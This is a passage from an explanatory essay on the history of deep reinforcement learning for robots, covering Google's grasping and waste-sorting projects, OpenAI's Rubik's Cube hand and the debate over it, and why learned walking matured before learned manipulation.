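The 96% success rate comes from 714 attempts, 102 by each of the seven arms, on objects not in the training data. The 2016 method, trained on its own 900,000 attempts, scored 78% in the same test, so QT-Opt did better with less practice. More practice still helped, since training on only 320,000 of the stored attempts lowered the success rate from 87% to 78%.

The test was easy in some ways. The arm could pick up any object, any lift counted, and the object then fell back into the bin. When one arm had to clear a bin of 28 objects in 30 attempts, it succeeded in two of five trials. Its grasp success rate fell from 88% over the first 20 attempts to 76% over all 30, because the last objects were small and often stuck in a corner. A warehouse operator would usually want a particular item put in a particular place, and would want the difficult items moved too.

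### The cost of another skill

QT-Opt needed more than half a million attempts to learn one skill. If every further skill needed as many, a general-purpose robot would be impractical. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) tried to share attempts across skills by training one network on twelve related tasks with seven arms. The tasks used plastic food and a divided plate, and included lifting any object, lifting a named object such as a carrot, and putting an object into a particular section of the plate.

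The sharing relies on using one attempt as training data for several tasks. When an arm trying to lift anything lifts a sausage, the attempt also counts as a success for "lift the sausage" and a failure for "lift the carrot". The arms lifted the sausage in only 800 of 5,400 deliberate attempts, but the data for "lift anything" contained another 11,200 sausage lifts. A policy trained on all of these successes, but only on the failures from the deliberate attempts, lifted the sausage 3% of the time. The twelve-task policy lifted it 39% of the time. It learned from the same successes but also from far more failures, in which the arms had often picked up the wrong object.

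In 100 test attempts at each task, the success rate averaged 58%, ranging from 89% for lifting any object to 29% for the worst task. A robot could therefore be good at picking up objects but unreliable at picking up the right one or putting it in the right place.

Kalashnikov and colleagues then added two tasks that no earlier attempt had accomplished, lifting a cloth and covering an object with it. After 11,000 attempts at the first and 3,000 at the second, which took less than a day on seven arms, the robots succeeded 70% and 44% of the time. Another 10,000 and 6,000 attempts raised these rates to 92% and 79%. Without the data from the older tasks, the initial rates would have been 33% and 5%.

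Abbeel had promised in 2017 that teaching a robot a new skill would take a day. These results partly support him, since a new task reached 70% success in a day, but that took seven robots and a large store of data from earlier attempts. The day also excludes some human work. Robots could test automatically whether a grasp had succeeded, but checking whether the fingers closed doesn't show whether a robot has covered an object. For each task, people had to provide examples of successes and near misses and keep correcting the network that classified the results, which took about 5,000 labelled images per task. They also had to decide which tasks were similar enough to share data. A job like folding shirts would need a new classifier, some way to unfold the shirt after each attempt, and a starting policy that sometimes succeeds.

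### Everyday Robots

Google had been trying to turn robotics into a business as well as a research subject. It bought several robot companies in 2013 but had no settled plan for them. Hans Peter Brøndmo joined X, Alphabet's laboratory for ambitious projects, in January 2016 to work out what to do with the staff and technology of nine acquired robot companies. In a later essay for Wired, whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *Inside Google’s 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body*, he recalled that Andy Rubin, who had been in charge, had suddenly left, that people were confused, and that Google's founders offered guidance on occasional visits.

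Everyday Robots came out of this work. It built a one-armed robot on wheels and tried to make it useful around people. gHacks dates the project's launch to 2019, and it left X to become a separate Alphabet company in 2021. That November, in *Everyday robots are (slowly) leaving the lab*, Brøndmo (2021) named sorting trash, wiping café tables and tidying chairs as the sort of work he had in mind. He placed help for older people in "a more distant future". These goals were modest by the standards of the time.

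#### Sorting waste in offices

*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023), by staff of Everyday Robots and Google, gives the most thorough account of how well the robots worked. It describes a system that sorted waste into recycling, compost and landfill bins. Twenty robots practised in a "classroom" of 20 waste stations, making 540,000 attempts over four months. A fleet of 23 robots made another 32,500 attempts at 30 stations in three office buildings. In total, training used 9,527 hours of robot experience, about twelve times as much as QT-Opt had needed for grasping.

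QT-Opt was still the core of the learning method, but it needed a lot of support. A scripted policy that grasped something about 20% of the time produced the early data. Training in simulation provided more data, and a network made the simulated images look realistic. The robots then worked through 15 tasks of increasing difficulty, from lifting any object to sorting all of them, because successes at the full job were too rare at the start to learn from. A separate vision system, trained on 30,000 labelled examples, marked each misplaced object with a coloured dot that indicated the right bin. For the reward, people looked at images of each attempt and labelled whether the robot had sorted an object.

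The system depended on much of this support. The complete version sorted 84% of misplaced objects in nine difficult scenes modelled on the offices, with up to 20 attempts per scene. It sorted 59% without the coloured dots and 67% when trained only in simulation. More practice on physical robots also improved results in scenes with objects the robots had never handled, such as a banana and a face mask. This added to the evidence from 2016 and 2018 that robots get better at handling unfamiliar objects as their data grow.

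Moving to a different building did not hurt performance in itself. When the researchers set up the same kind of scene in both places, the robots succeeded 92.7% of the time in the classroom and 93% in the offices. Real waste was harder. The team measured how much the robots reduced contamination, meaning the weight of waste in the wrong bins:

| Deployment | Length | Station visits | Reduction in contamination |
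|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 – April 2022 | 165 days | 15 | 53% |
| August 2021 – February 2022 | 160 days | 51 | 52% |
| May – August 2022 | 104 days | 277 | 39% |

The "up to 53%" in the paper's summary comes from only 15 visits. The 39% is better evidence because it comes from many more visits, and from offices that had filled up again after the pandemic. It isn't directly comparable with the 84%, which counts objects instead of weight, but the shortfall is easy to explain, because office workers left overflowing bins, spilled liquids, tightly packed rubbish and packaging too big for the gripper.

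These numbers also make it hard to see how the robots could have paid for themselves. Herzog and colleagues report 3,803 station visits over 14 months, although the table lists only 343. Even the larger number is only about nine visits a day for the whole fleet of 23 robots. The pandemic explains part of this, but a robot that only sorts waste would be idle for most of the day in a normal office too. It would need several other jobs, and it would have to learn each one.

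#### Why Alphabet closed it

Alphabet shut down Everyday Robots in early 2023. Wessling (2023), in *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs*, reports that the closure was part of budget cuts that eliminated about 12,000 jobs, 6% of Alphabet's workforce. Everyday Robots had more than 200 employees, according to The Robot Report, and Morris (2023), in *Alphabet’s layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria*, reports that Alphabet switched off over 100 robots. Some of the staff and technology stayed at Alphabet. According to X's *Everyday Robots*, the project became part of robotics at Google DeepMind, whose later robot models relied much more on human examples.

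The announced reason was therefore financial, and Brøndmo also cited money and time. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) quotes him as saying that building such complex systems went "way beyond" what venture-funded start-ups had historically had the patience for. He feared that Silicon Valley would remain too impatient. As the project's former head, he had an obvious reason to blame impatience rather than the robots, but he did not claim that they had been nearly ready. According to a summary of his essay relayed in Slashdot's *What a Google Exec Learned After 7 Years*, he expected flexible robots to take much longer than Silicon Valley promised.

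Performance was still rising with more data when the project closed, so the technical results don't show that learning on physical robots had reached a dead end. But after seven years the robots could do only a few light jobs, with frequent mistakes, and adding another job still took thousands of attempts and a good deal of human labelling. This made the project vulnerable to a budget cut. A more patient owner might have kept paying for it, but Alphabet was cutting costs, and more practice on a hundred robots was expensive, with no certainty about how much they would improve.

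## OpenAI's robot hand, trained in simulation, 2018–2021

Practice on physical arms was slow and expensive, so OpenAI moved all of it into a simulator, where a data centre could run thousands of simulated hands at once. OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand there that turned a block in its palm in 2018 and solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. In October 2020 the company decided to stop its robotics research.

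### Domain randomization

A policy trained in a single simulated world can depend on that world's errors. If the simulated block is rougher than the real one, for example, the policy may learn too weak a grip. Engineers can measure the real hand and correct the simulator, but they can't simulate contact exactly.

OpenAI relied on domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy also works in the real world. Suppose engineers believe that the friction coefficient between finger and block is 0.5, but it is really 0.6. A policy trained only at 0.5 has had no practice with the real value. If the simulator instead draws a new value between 0.35 and 0.65 for each attempt, the policy has to handle the whole range, including 0.6, so the engineers only need to know a range that contains the real value.

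The idea worked for images first. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. The network located objects in real pictures to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in a cluttered scene.

Physics is harder to randomize than appearance, because variation cannot make up for an effect that the simulator leaves out. Irpan (2019), one of the researchers behind QT-Opt, gives the example of two magnets in a simulator without magnetism. No amount of variation in friction and mass will make them move like real magnets. He adds that many of the best transfers from simulation involve vision, in tasks where the physics hardly matters or is easy to simulate. Nearly all interesting manipulation, he says, depends on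 the physics.

### Dactyl, 2018

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes OpenAI's system, Dactyl, which used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand sold since 2005. The hand can move in 24 independent ways, compared with seven for a typical robot arm, and few people had managed to control it well. It had to turn a block in its palm to a given orientation, after which it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations.

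The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target. A movement that cut the angle from 1.0 to 0.9 radians earned 0.1. Reaching the target added 5, and dropping the block subtracted 20.

About twelve times a second, the policy chose one of 11 settings for each of the 20 joints it controlled. It chose each joint's setting separately, so the network had to output only 220 numbers rather than compare every combination of settings, as an Atari-style program would have done. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts a policy in small steps, making actions more likely if they led to a better return than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one. OpenAI reused the code from OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2.

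At the start of each attempt, the simulator drew new values for physical properties. The masses of the block and of the parts of the hand varied from half to one and a half times their normal values, friction varied by 30% either way, and the block's size by 5%. Gravity changed slightly in strength and direction. The team also added delays, slack in the motors and small random shoves to stand in for effects they could not model.

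The policy's input doesn't include which version of the physics is in use, and a single observation seldom reveals it. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore used a network with memory, which can use the block's earlier responses to adjust. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could predict from the contents of this memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the physical hand, the median number of rotations was 13 with memory and 3.5 without it.

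A second network, trained only on simulated images, estimated the block's position and orientation from three ordinary cameras. On real images, it was off by an average of 5 degrees and 9 millimetres. Dactyl also used a motion-capture system to track markers on its fingertips. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, the team ignored the hand's touch sensors, whose readings were too hard to simulate.

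Learning the task took about three years of simulated experience without randomization and about a hundred years with it. OpenAI simulated the hundred years in 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores.

The table shows the number of consecutive rotations on the physical hand, with ten trials for each row.

| Object and setup | Best trial | Median trial |
|---|---|---|
| Block, located by cameras | 46 | 11.5 |
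| Block, located by motion capture | 50 | 13 |
| Block, motion capture, one wrist joint locked | 50 | 28.5 |
| Eight-sided prism, motion capture | 27 | 5 |
| Block, motion capture, trained without randomization | 6 | 0 |

The hand could not do the task without randomization, but even with it, performance was worse on the physical hand than in simulation. The policy with a median of 13 rotations on the physical hand had a median of 50 in simulation. The best trials were also far better than the median. OpenAI released a video of 50 rotations in a row, but the ten trials with cameras ended after 46, 28, 26, 15, 13, 10, 8, 3, 2 and 1. Those trials total 152 successful rotations and ten failures, a success rate of about 94% per rotation.

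The skill was also narrow. The hand needed further training to handle the prism, and with a ball it managed only a few rotations in a row. It kept breaking, most often at the wrist joint that carried the heaviest load. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) reports that one engineer got much better results than his colleagues from the same policy because his faster laptop hid a timing bug.

In Axios' *A robot hand is a breakthrough for more capable AI*, Blake Richards, an outside researcher at the University of Toronto, called the work "a very exciting result". Jonas Schneider, who led robotics engineering at OpenAI, expected new chips to speed up training by several orders of magnitude within four years. Axios added that the hand was not ready for factories because many of its movements were still awkward.

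### The Rubik's Cube, 2019

A Rubik's Cube is much harder to handle than a block. Its 26 outer pieces rub against one another, and a face slightly out of line can jam the others. The hand had to turn one face without twisting the rest or dropping the cube.

Dactyl's engineers had spent months choosing the ranges of variation by hand. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated this step in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), using a method called automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulated world, where the cube might always be 5.7 centimetres wide. The software repeatedly sets one property to the edge of its current range and counts how many targets the policy reaches. If the average is above an upper threshold, the software widens the range a little, and if it is below a lower threshold, the software narrows the range. The task therefore gets harder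 only when the policy performs well enough. By the end, the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

Akkaya and colleagues first compared the two methods on the old block task. After about two weeks of training each, the policy with automatic ranges had a median of 11.5 rotations on the physical hand, compared with 1 for the policy with hand-chosen ranges. A policy trained for much longer with automatic ranges reached 42.

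OpenAI's researchers also ran the 2018 policy again on their current equipment, and its median fell from 13 to 2. They presumed that the cause was the changes they had made to the hand and the simulation since 2018, including rerouting cables, extending the rubber on the fingertips and strengthening the tendons. A working robot needs repairs and replacement parts, so a policy this sensitive to hardware changes would be hard to use in a factory. The wider ranges of automatic randomization were partly a remedy for this sensitivity.

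#### What the network did

A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, calculated the moves needed to solve the Rubik's Cube, and the neural network only carried them out. At each step, the hand either turned the top face by 90 degrees or flipped the whole cube to bring a different face to the top.

In most of the tests, sensors inside the cube also measured the angles of its faces. The team started with the Giiker cube, a toy with built-in sensors and a Bluetooth transmitter. The original registers only quarter turns, so they replaced its insides with sensors that measured the angle of each face to within about 5 degrees. Cameras tracked the position and orientation of the whole cube. In other tests, the face angles were also estimated from camera images. For these, the team used an ordinary cube with a corner cut off each centre sticker to make the sticker's orientation visible. Motion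 capture tracked the fingertips in both versions.

Over several months of training on 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, the policy accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, 130 times as much as Dactyl had needed for the block.

#### Success rates

The researchers tested the hand by having it scramble a solved cube. Scrambling takes the same kinds of movement as solving, and this way nobody had to prepare the cube before each trial. They drew one scramble at random from the software that official competitions use and repeated it ten times for each policy. The scramble took 43 steps, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips.

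| Training | Source of the face angles | Average steps completed | Reached halfway | Completed the scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
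| The same best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI publicized its best policy's success rate as 60% for scrambles that take 15 turns to undo and 20% for the hardest scrambles, which take 26. Both figures come from the same ten trials, of which six got at least halfway through the sequence and two completed it. With so few trials, the true rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure is about 3% to 56%.

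The hand was fairly reliable at each step, despite its low completion rate. A trial stopped at the first failure, so the best policy failed at most ten times in 278 steps, a success rate of at least 96% per step. But at 96.4% per step, a hand would complete 43 steps in a row only about 21% of the time. A human worker who drops something can usually pick it up and carry on, whereas OpenAI's hand could continue after a drop only if someone put the cube back.

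The policy could still turn and flip the cube in some conditions it had never trained for, such as when the hand wore a rubber glove, had some of its fingers tied together, or was prodded with a plush giraffe. The team did not count successes in these tests, but they measured adaptation across 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube. Flips took about 1.6 seconds less once the policy had adapted to the physics of its particular simulation, and they slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory.

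### The announcement and the dispute

OpenAI presented the work in a blog post, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), as progress towards general-purpose robots. Andrychowicz, of OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* that "this approach is the approach to widespread adoption of robotics". He reasoned that a Rubik's Cube is among the most complicated rigid objects, so others should not be much harder. He expected the method to work for soft objects too. Scholastic Upfront, a magazine for schools, wrote that the work could one day lead to robots that reliably sort packages in a warehouse.

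Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, objected to the title because people think of solving a Rubik's Cube as working out the moves, which a conventional algorithm had done. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that he also complained about the low success rate, the modified cube and hand, and the lack of evidence that the skill carried over to other objects. He called the work impressive and suggested "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" as a better title.

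Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he was "surprised and saddened by all the bad faith criticism". Marcus replied that his points were facts. The Next Web reported the exchange and also quoted Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, who found the research interesting but disliked OpenAI's "weapons-grade press releases".

The solver matters little to the question of robot labour. Computers could already solve a Rubik's Cube easily, and the hard part was manipulating it with robot fingers. OpenAI had also named the solver, Kociemba's algorithm, in its blog post. But Marcus was right that the title would mislead people who read no further. The Washington Post reported in its headline that the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its own — just like a human".

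Irpan did not mind the solver, but he was disappointed that he could not find anywhere in the blog post that the 60% figure depended on a cube with built-in sensors. He had assumed that the system used only cameras. The sensors are a more serious matter than the solver because the parcels in a warehouse do not report their own state by Bluetooth, as the cube did.

Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who led the robotics team, replied to Marcus that the team had results without the sensors, but weaker ones because of the vision system, which he thought they could improve. When Marcus said that the success rate for a full scramble without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The published tests support Marcus, since the hand did not complete the scramble in any of the ten trials with cameras. Zaremba may have known of successes outside those tests. Ten failures in ten trials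 are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

Two roboticists raised doubts more relevant to robot labour. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT had been "kind of amazed" by the 2018 result, but she was wary of a method that learns each new skill largely from scratch. She pointed out that a competent adult learning to whip something with a spoon does not have to relearn motor control. Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan thought OpenAI's results gave the false impression that one system could be applied to task after task, when each task had required "a huge amount of engineering".

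The history of the project supports Berenson. OpenAI's simulated hand solved the cube in July 2017, after two months' work, but the physical hand took until October 2019. Much of the effort went into the simulator. Irpan points out that the team had calibrated 264 values for the simulated hand in 2018, and that a later correction to its tendons roughly tripled performance, from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3. The correction made this difference even though OpenAI wrote that automatic randomization "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world". Irpan concluded that randomization replaces some of an engineer's time with computing time, and that the amount depends on how easy the task is to simulate. A folded shirt or a sink full of dishes would be much harder to simulate than a cube.

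The choice of puzzle also made the robot seem more capable than it was. TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning helped robots solve Rubik's Cube* argues that people were more impressed by the hand because they find the cube mentally difficult. It suggests that a better test would be lacing a shoe or buttoning a shirt, which take nimble fingers but little thought.

### Why OpenAI closed the team

The closure became public in July 2021, when Zaremba mentioned on a podcast that he had disbanded the robotics team. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had made the decision in October 2020, and that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning guided by human feedback, were producing faster progress.

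Zaremba's own explanation was mostly about data. In Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*, he says the team had expected to "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning", but he had since come to think that pretraining was far cheaper. A pretrained network first learns from a huge store of existing material, as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had done by predicting the next word in a text. Robotics had no comparable store, though many other fields had plenty of data.

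The team had 13,000 years of experience but was still short of data, because all of that experience came from one simulated hand and one kind of cube. None of it involved cups, zips or cupboard doors. A simulator provides unlimited practice, but only at the tasks that someone has built into it. GPT-3's training text, by contrast, already covered a very wide range of subjects before OpenAI did any work.

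Zaremba also thought that models that were very good at interpreting video would make manipulation much easier to learn, but they needed far more computing power than text models and might be too large to control a robot in real time. OpenAI preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems to a field with several.

He said that he believed in the approach "quite strongly", and that the team would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can learn any task a person can, and robotics no longer looked like the quickest route to it. OpenAI therefore closed the team to put its staff and money into other work, which is weaker evidence against the approach than a technical dead end would be.

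Later research partly supports his view. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, says reinforcement learning in simulation is still the main method for turning objects in the hand, a skill that people find hard to demonstrate to a robot. It traces a line from OpenAI's work to later systems such as Visual Dexterity, which turns objects of unfamiliar shapes with the hand facing down.

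But when the podcast's host asked how he would build a robotics company, Zaremba said he would look for a large market with fairly simple movements, hire plenty of people, collect a million recorded movements and train a model on them. He did not propose more simulation. He still called reinforcement learning very powerful, but said he would "double down on supervised learning".

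## Why the method worked for walking sooner than for handling objects, 2018–2024

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that they had trained a neural network by deep reinforcement learning in a simulator and then used it to make a physical four-legged robot run. Nine months later, OpenAI announced that a robot hand trained in much the same way had solved a Rubik's Cube. By 2024 several companies said they were using the method in four-legged robots, while learned manipulation had few uses outside laboratories. The main reason is probably that engineers can set up the simulator and the reward for walking once, but have to repeat much of this work for each new kind of object and task.

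### Irpan's essay

Alex Irpan was working on robotics at Google in February 2018, when he published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. He wrote that whenever people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought this was right at least 70% of the time (Irpan, 2018). He believed the method could work eventually, but complained that impressive videos didn't show how much effort went into them and that newcomers always underestimated the difficulty.

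Irpan's main example of wasted experience came from Atari games, the method's best-known success. Rainbow, an improved version of DeepMind's Atari player, DQN, needed about 18 million frames per game, or 83 hours of play, before its median score across 57 games reached human level. Most people learn an Atari game within minutes. The 2015 version of DQN did not reach a human-level median even after 200 million frames.

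Training was also unreliable. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a pendulum, a task with a single motor and a reward that rises steadily as the pendulum approaches vertical. Only the random numbers differed between runs, yet seven worked and three failed. "A 30% failure rate counts as working," he wrote. A researcher with a simulated pendulum can run the training again, but a team that has spent months collecting grasps may be unable to tell whether it has a bug, bad settings or bad luck.

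Irpan thought other methods usually gave better results when the aim was just to get something working. The published research of Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of walking robots, relied mostly on conventional control, although many people assumed the company used reinforcement learning. The best practical uses of deep reinforcement learning he could find in any field were two Google projects, one to save power in data centres and one to design neural networks.

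In the successes, the program could usually practise almost without limit, the researchers had simplified the problem, and the reward was hard to exploit and came soon after the action that earned it. A robot arm in a real kitchen meets few of these conditions. Irpan thought the prospects were worth revisiting in a few years. He expected progress from faster computers, from programs that predict the results of their actions, and from training on human examples before reinforcement learning, as with the original AlphaGo. He also noted that a more varied training environment can make learning easier, because the policy cannot rely on the quirks of one setting.

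### Experience and exploration

OpenAI's hand had accumulated 13,000 years of simulated experience by the time it could manipulate the cube. If 100 physical hands had shared this practice, running day and night without a breakdown, they would have needed 130 years.

A narrower skill takes far less training. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed their own experiments at Google, Berkeley and elsewhere. They report that physical robot arms can learn to open a door or stack Lego bricks in two to four hours if the software supplies the positions of the objects. A four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch in two hours using an algorithm from the same family. A single skill therefore took about as long to learn in both cases. But one walking skill can take a robot through much of a building, whereas an arm that has learned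 to open a door still can't stack bricks.

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that algorithms that reuse old attempts need about a tenth as much data as those that use only new ones. Learning a model, a network that predicts what each action will do, can cut the amount by another factor of ten. With such a model, a four-legged robot learned to walk from five minutes of data. But small prediction errors add up over a long plan, and the actual motion can quickly diverge from the predicted one after a contact. This makes it hard to plan a long sequence of pushes and grasps.

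A robot has to succeed by accident before it can learn from success. This exploration problem is worst when rewards are sparse. Walking gives much more feedback. Tang and colleagues note that the reward can be based on the gap between the robot's actual speed and its target speed, and this gap changes with almost every leg movement.

Researchers often avoid the difficulty of exploration by writing a simple script that sometimes succeeds, as Google did for grasping. Ibarz and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, letting a policy collect its own data only once it succeeds at least 20% of the time. A grasping script is easy to write because a gripper that closes in a full bin will often catch something, but writing a script that folds a crumpled shirt one time in five would probably take a research project of its own.

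Human examples can also provide early successes, but the robot may not keep what it learns from them. Reinforcement learning usually starts with many random actions, which can quickly ruin a policy trained to imitate people. If researchers instead add the examples to the stored attempts, the network has too few bad actions to compare with the good ones. It may learn that holding the cup is valuable without learning which movements lead there.

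Exploration can fail in walking too. Irpan describes a simulated two-legged runner, rewarded for forward speed, that ended up moving along on its back. He guesses that it first learned that falling forward was better than standing still, then that a hard push produced a backflip and a little more reward. By then, it was easier to get better at sliding than to stand up and learn to run.

### Rewards and resets

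A reward can favour the wrong behaviour even when the robot explores well. In a Lego-stacking experiment that Irpan recounts, a simulated arm had to lift a red block and put it on a blue one. To encourage lifting, the researchers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm tipped the block over, which raised the bottom face without lifting the block. Irpan also repeats a story he had only heard in a talk, about a simulated hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail. It punched the nail with its fingers. After the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

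Designers can add more terms to the reward, but these may prevent good behaviour as well as bad. Ibarz and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded more as its gripper gets closer to a door handle. If the gripper arrives at the wrong angle, the robot has to back away and try again, which reduces its reward. If the reward for closeness is too large, the robot may never discover that backing away helps.

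Training on a physical robot also requires a way to measure the reward. A simulator contains the exact position of every object, but a physical robot may have only a camera image. For one door-opening experiment, researchers attached a motion sensor to measure the angles of the door and its handle. Researchers have also used motion capture to measure a walking robot's speed. Training in simulation removes this difficulty for both walking and handling, but someone still has to define success for each new handling task. Hwangbo and colleagues could express every command to their walking robot as a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, but no similar set of numbers covers folding, pouring, wiping and buttoning.

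After each attempt, the robot and its surroundings have to be reset. A walking robot that has fallen has to stand up, which is a single skill it can learn. An arm needs a different reset for each task, and some results, such as spilled water or a broken egg, cannot be undone. In experiments where arms pushed objects around in a bin for long periods without supervision, researchers gave the bin sloping edges so that nothing could fall out. This works for plastic toys in a bin but not for plates on a dining table. Ibarz and colleagues call repeating a task without human help "still an unsolved problem for a large range of tasks".

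Even a task that resets itself needs supervision. One group of robots practised around the clock, but the researchers noticed that the ceiling lights went off for part of the night, leaving images too dark for training. Ibarz and colleagues therefore advise checking the data regularly, even when the robots seem to be working.

### Damage and wear

Exploration usually involves random movements, which can damage motors and gearboxes. Walking robots are at greater risk than arms because they fall repeatedly while learning, and according to Ibarz and colleagues the falls quickly damage them. Google could protect its grasping arms with fairly simple rules. The software rejected any movement outside the space above the bin and limited the arm's speed, and a force sensor could stop the arm if it hit something. But these rules also restrict what an arm can learn, since an arm confined to the space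 above a bin can't practise putting dishes in a cupboard.

Wear also changes a robot after training, so policies for both grasping and walking may need further training later. The best policy from Google's 2016 grasping project lost 5% of its performance after as few as 800 grasps on one robot because the gripper's fingers had degraded. A robot that picks 600 items an hour would make that many grasps in 80 minutes. Ibarz and colleagues write that in extreme cases a learned walking policy stopped working after a few weeks.

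Training in simulation avoids most of the damage that a real robot would suffer while learning. This helps walking more than grasping because falls were the bigger problem. Success then depends on whether the simulator is accurate enough.

### Contact and soft materials in a simulator

A four-legged robot on a hard floor touches the world mostly with its feet, and its body stays the same wherever it walks. After many experiments with Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, Ibarz and colleagues concluded that the main errors in its simulator came from the motors and from unmodelled delays between sensing and acting. Engineers can measure both on the robot without knowing where it will walk.

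With an arm, more of the uncertainty comes from the objects. Measuring the arm's motors precisely doesn't show how slippery a wet cup is or how a shirt will crumple. Tang and colleagues report that researchers who train robots to fold cloth often limit the robot to a few ready-made movements, such as picking up a corner and putting it down elsewhere, or flinging the cloth to spread it out. The robot then has to choose where to use each movement, but it doesn't have to work out how to control the fabric at every instant.

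Training in simulation can also work for tasks that involve contact. James and colleagues, whose experiment Ibarz and colleagues describe, trained a version of QT-Opt on simulated grasps and used another network to make real camera images look like simulated ones. The trained system grasped objects 70% of the time without any practice on a physical arm, and 91% of the time after 5,000 physical grasps. Earlier training had needed more than 500,000 physical grasps to do as well. The simulator was good enough for picking objects out of a bin, where small errors are acceptable because the gripper can try again.

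### Variety and long tasks

A network usually works best on things that resemble its training data, so Google had trained QT-Opt on about 1,000 objects. Ibarz and colleagues write that a robot meant to grasp anything may need data from thousands of objects, and that a policy meant to work on any arm may need thousands of variations of the arm.

Ground varies too, but a programmer can generate slopes, steps and rough patches automatically, and the robot's goal stays the same on all of them. Objects differ in what people do with them as well as in shape. A mug and a vase may have similar outlines, but a robot should wash one and put flowers in the other. To train a robot on both, someone has to build the objects in the simulator and write a reward for each task. According to Tang and colleagues, this variety prevents researchers from using the usual simulator method for general pick-and-place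 work, because they cannot list all the objects and tasks in advance.

Robots can share knowledge between tasks by learning one model that works for many goals. In visual foresight, robots handle hundreds of objects without any particular task, and a network learns to predict the next camera images from the robot's actions. A person then specifies a goal, such as moving an apple to a plate, and the robot searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to that goal. Ibarz and colleagues report that the method could rearrange objects, fold shorts and cover an object with a towel without retraining for each task. But its performance was inconsistent, partly because the robot sometimes chose actions that worked less well than the network had predicted. Complex tasks were also difficult to plan.

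Long tasks make most of these problems worse. If a robot is rewarded only for a finished sandwich, the algorithm has to work out which of several thousand movements helped. The robot also has to combine skills it learned separately, and each skill must leave things in a suitable state for the next. Tang and colleagues found that the vast majority of successes with deep reinforcement learning on robots were in short tasks, such as walking at a given speed or turning an object in the hand.

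Even a long walk can be a short task for the learning algorithm, because the robot repeats a similar stride and returns to nearly the same posture each time. If it stumbles, it may recover on the next step and lose only a second. Making a sandwich takes a series of different actions, and a mistake with the bread can affect everything that follows.

### How four-legged robots learned to walk

The Zurich robot, ANYmal, is about the size of a medium dog and has 12 joints. Hwangbo and colleagues describe its rigid links and good bearings as easy to simulate with standard physics. The motors were harder to simulate because each one's response to a command depends on its internal spring, its control software and delays in its electronics. No available equations described all this accurately enough.

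They therefore recorded commands to the physical robot's joints and the turning forces that resulted, and trained a neural network, which they called an actuator net, to predict the forces from the commands. During simulation, the policy chose a target position for each joint, the actuator net predicted the force the motor would produce, and the simulator used ordinary physics to calculate how the body would move. Training the actuator net required some data from the physical robot, but the robot didn't need to practise walking.

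This simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a personal computer with one graphics processor, and no training session took more than eleven hours. A session therefore provided at most about 11,000 hours of simulated experience, or 15 months. OpenAI's 13,000 years is roughly ten thousand times as much. The comparison shows how little training walking had come to need, but it exaggerates the general difference between walking and handling, because a Rubik's Cube is an unusually demanding object and OpenAI varied its simulator very widely.

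The policy also performed well on the physical robot. Hwangbo and colleagues compared it with the best existing controller for ANYmal by giving both the same series of random speed commands:

| Measure | Learned policy | Existing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in speed | 0.143 m/s | 0.231 m/s |
| Average turning force at the joints | 8.23 Nm | 11.7 Nm |
| Average mechanical power | 78.1 W | 97.3 W |

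A separately trained policy broke the robot's speed record by 25%, and another let it get up after falling in awkward positions. Skilled engineers needed months to tune existing controllers for each robot, or even for each new manoeuvre. The learned policies all used the same code, so the team only had to change the task description and retrain. In a test of steady forward running, the physical robot's average speed was off by 2.2%, only slightly worse than in simulation.

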